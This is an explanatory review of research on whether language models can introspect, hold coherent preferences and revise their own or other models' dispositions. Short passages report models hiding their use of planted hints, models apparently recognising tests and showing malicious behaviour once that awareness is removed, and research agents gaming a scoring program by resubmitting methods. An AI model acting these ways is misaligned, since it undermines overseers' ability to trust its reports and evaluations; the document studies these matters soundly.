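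In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced it with the inside part of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the outside part at the same strength had this effect in only 5% of trials. Most of a concept's representation therefore seems to contribute very little to the model's reports.

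A model can also use information that isn't in its J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. The word did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, and the model answered correctly. This is a little like Morris's gorilla, which people can see once they attend to it. A preference might likewise guide a model's choices but become reportable only when someone asks the right question. However, the experiment tested grammar, and the method finds only concepts with one-token names, so it couldn't identify "wanting to seem helpful" as a single concept.

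### Noticing a planted thought

In an earlier experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked models directly about their internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a certain word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to isolate the pattern for that word. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

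Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, got both answers right in about 20% of trials when Lindsey added the pattern at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey added nothing, none of the standard models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The patterns produced no extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the models agreeable. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so it couldn't have found out by reading its own output.

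Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four conditions. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered internally that it is in that state, and not merely have been about to say the word. The experiment gives good evidence that the first three conditions are met, but only indirect evidence for the fourth.

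Later studies suggest that models are better at detecting a disturbance than at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could often detect that something was unusual but not identify what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and attributed the ability largely to the training a model receives after it has learned from text. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared six small models and found that the ability appeared reliably at two to three billion weights, while models with one billion did no better than chance.

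Planted thoughts don't occur in a model's ordinary use, so results from planting them may not apply there. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly addresses this concern. It reports that the components of a model that detect planted anomalies also help it report signals that arise within it. But the model had first been trained to make such reports, and the paper takes no position on whether a model has privileged access without that training.

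Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. Lindsey forced a model to answer "bread" when bread had nothing to do with the question, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the pattern for bread in its earlier activations, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the answer as intended. The model apparently checked what it had been about to say, which is a kind of introspection, but it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people in the photograph experiment made up reasons for praising a face they had rejected.

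### Reporting the weights behind a choice

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested preferences more directly, rather than passing thoughts like the one about bread. Its design was close to that of the study of people choosing homes, and it tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

The researchers made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each. They then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices without stating the weights. The models couldn't use common sense to guess the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

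After training, the models' new choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. In a second round, they trained the models on examples of correct reports and tested their reports for other characters. They also tested reports of weights the models already used for characters absent from the training, such as the weights for Jean Valjean choosing a cereal.

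| Correlation between reported weights and those guiding the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New weights, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New weights, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

After practice, the models came fairly close to the 0.80 that people had reached in one of the home studies. But the models were answering as Macbeth, while the people were reporting their own tastes. An actor could learn exactly what Macbeth looks for in a condo without learning anything about his own taste in housing.

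It is also unclear whether the models introspected, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model to choose low ceilings might also teach it to say that it values low ceilings, without any introspection when it answers. And unlike Morris and his collaborators, Plunkett's team didn't ask outside observers to estimate the weights from the same choices, so the models haven't passed the test that people passed.

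The design builds on work by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples of a general tendency, such as taking risks. When the researchers asked such a model about its attitude to lotteries, it described itself as risk-seeking, although neither the conversation nor the training examples had described it that way. As Lindsey notes, other researchers later got a similar result by adding a fixed pattern to the activations instead of retraining the weights. This result makes it more likely that the reports depend partly on the model's internal state.

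These experiments covered what the models were disposed to choose and how much each attribute counted, but not whether the models knew where those dispositions came from. A model that correctly calls itself risk-seeking may not know that researchers had recently made it that way, much as Bem and McConnell's students could report their new opinions without realizing that their opinions had changed.

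### Introspection or good guessing?

Some reports that look introspective are inferences that anyone could make. One study found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) argued that this did not require introspection. They found that models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

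Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for introspection in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and each model did better than a different model trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. Nora's identical twin might likewise guess Nora's bakery order better than a stranger could, just by considering her own tastes.

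Even if a model does predict its own behavior from the inside, it may only be working out its answer in advance and reporting it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that this is a very limited kind of introspection. Nora could learn from it that she was going to buy the lemon tart, but not how much the tart's sharpness counted in her choice.

Other results are negative. Song and colleagues compared models' statements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes experiments on the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. When researchers planted hints in the question, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. In a 2023 experiment, examples in which the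 correct answer always came first swayed models' answers, much as position swayed the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right.

The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that models can have such access for some tasks under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable. People's access to their own minds could be described in much the same way.

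### Are a model's preferences coherent?

A model could be wrong about its preferences and still have fairly orderly ones. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested for orderly preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether a utility function could account for the answers.

People and models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers used what is called a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average. If two outcomes have averages μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the probability of choosing the first is

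P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. With averages of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the fraction is 1 and the probability is about 84%. With equal averages it is 50%. If a model usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of averages would fit.

According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the main finding of Mazeika and colleagues was that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. They conclude that language models have value systems of their own that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. The trend is good evidence that the models' choices aren't random, but weaker evidence about where those choices come from, because a larger model might also have absorbed a more consistent picture of what people prefer.

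A model may also choose differently in a test than it would elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's J-space during behavioural tests. Removing those patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that hadn't appeared before.

### An early test of reflection

Preferences can be coherent without being stable. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues tried to measure whether a model would keep its preferences after examining them. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

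For every pair of cards in a set of six from the card game Dominion, the models had to say which card they would rather have in the game. The researchers then looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the card she started with. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked the model whether it wanted to remove the cycle, GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to do so every time, under all six wordings of the question.

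In another experiment, the models had to solve quadratic equations and start by factoring, which wouldn't work. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should change their approach. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change shortly before it made one, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. Lucassen and colleagues worried that an agent good at reconsidering failing plans might eventually reconsider the priorities that keep it safe, and drop them if they didn't survive examination.

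This worry is reasonable, but the experiments don't go far enough to confirm it. Both models were changing how they pursued a goal, not the goal itself. Someone who abandons factoring still wants to solve the equation, and a player who reorders her cards still wants to win. GPT-4 also only said that it would remove the cycles, and it had no way to do so.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models were more consistent, which extends one part of the 2024 findings. Their results don't show whether a model would revise its highest priorities on reflection. Lucassen and colleagues had already noted that a model that becomes more consistent might be settling into preferences that leave people free to correct it, or into ones that don't.

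### Changing a state on request

A model can change some of its activations when someone asks it to. Lindsey had models copy out a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word was stronger in their activations than when Lindsey told them not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

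Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could do arithmetic this way without writing it out. While Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting, it also had to work out 3² − 2. "Nine" appeared in its J-space, then "seven" at later layers, and neither affected the copied sentence.

The model was much worse at suppressing a concept. Telling it to ignore one made the concept appear more often than giving it no instruction, just as people who try not to think of a white bear find themselves thinking of one. In one case, the word "damn" appeared in the J-space after the model failed to suppress a thought.

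In these tests, the instructions named the thing to think about. Aoki and colleagues made the task harder by adapting neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. People have reduced their fear responses this way without being told which activity was being scored. In the adapted version, a language model had to repeat a given sentence 50 times and get the highest score it could. A small classifier calculated the score from the model's activations, for instance by how positive they looked, but the model received only the number.

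If the model could control the activations, they should have become more positive when positivity earned points and more negative when negativity did. In one typical set of results, the activations drifted upwards in both cases, and also when the scores were random. Across four models and three kinds of sentence, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect in the right direction, but all the effects were small and more than half came from one kind of sentence. The models had between 8 and 70 billion weights, so larger or newer ones might do better. An earlier study by Li Ji-An and colleagues reported successful control, but its examples showed what sort of text would score well.

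Models seem able to call up a concept that someone names, but they are poor at discovering by trial and error which internal state brings a reward. Even when they succeed, they change only their activations, which are closer to urges than to lasting dispositions. A model that thinks about aquariums on request is like a person who resists a cookie by picturing it as a lump of fat, and its weights are the same afterwards.

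### Changing a trained disposition

To change a model's disposition permanently, someone has to alter its weights. Gurnee and colleagues did this by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although the researchers hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space after the training, and removing them undid most of the improvement. Klemick thinks people change their values partly by putting them into words. This training looks similar, except that the researchers chose the words.

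In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here meant deferring to a user's mistaken belief. Teams of five agents read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

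For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would score 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across several tests, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, results of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

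For all ten faults, the leading method improved the target model on another test that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had contributed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

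About three-quarters of the methods trained the target model on its own outputs. To reduce sycophancy, nearly all of them trained it on answers in which it had stuck to the truth. The model already had the better disposition in some form, and training made it more common. The model didn't need to report why it had been giving in to people. The agents changed its dispositions by trying a treatment and measuring the result, much as doctors found that semaglutide reduces drinking.

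In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Anthropic had not yet given this version most of its usual training in good conduct. The agent could choose only the training examples. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, using only about 2,400 examples. The released version scored 72%. The agent had been working to improve results on this kind of audit, so the score may overstate how well the model behaves. The study also covered only ten known faults and didn't test whether the improvements would last through much further training.

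### How deep the changes go

Behaviour is the only one of the four depths of revision that an AI system has clearly reached in itself, as self-editing coding agents have done. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, but only to stop itself from reasoning for too long, which is closer to breaking a habit than to changing a preference.

The automated researchers made deeper changes to other models than to themselves. They changed learned dispositions, and in the main experiments they could also choose the objective that the training rewarded, which is roughly the third depth. But Chen and colleagues decided that sycophancy was a fault and how to measure it. A monitoring program detected attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

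People have changed their own preferences more than AI systems have. A smoker can weaken a learned craving by facing its cues, a drinker can take a drug that may alter the signal behind a craving, and both can judge the result by what they care about. Sonnet 5 showed that a model can retrain a more capable one when someone else supplies the standard. These experiments didn't let a model retrain itself by its own standard, so they can't show which preferences it would keep.
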